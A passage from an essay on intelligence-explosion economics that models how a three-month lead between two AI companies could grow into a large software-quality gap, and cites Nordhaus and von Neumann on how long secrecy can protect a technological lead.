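The feedback equation shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. If growth instead accelerates as Chan and colleagues' figures imply, the ratio is 1.7 in the third month of the explosion and about 14 in the fifteenth, though the lead is still three months.

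The real gap would probably be smaller, because the companies could learn from each other, which the calculation leaves out. Nordhaus notes that military advantages have always been temporary, from the bow and arrow to the drone, and expects rivals to follow closely behind anyone who develops superintelligence. He quotes von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that secrecy about a technology could protect a lead for "perhaps half a decade". Rivals in an ordinary arms race could still catch up after five years, but an intelligence explosion could finish in well under that time, so a leader might not need to keep its secrets for long.
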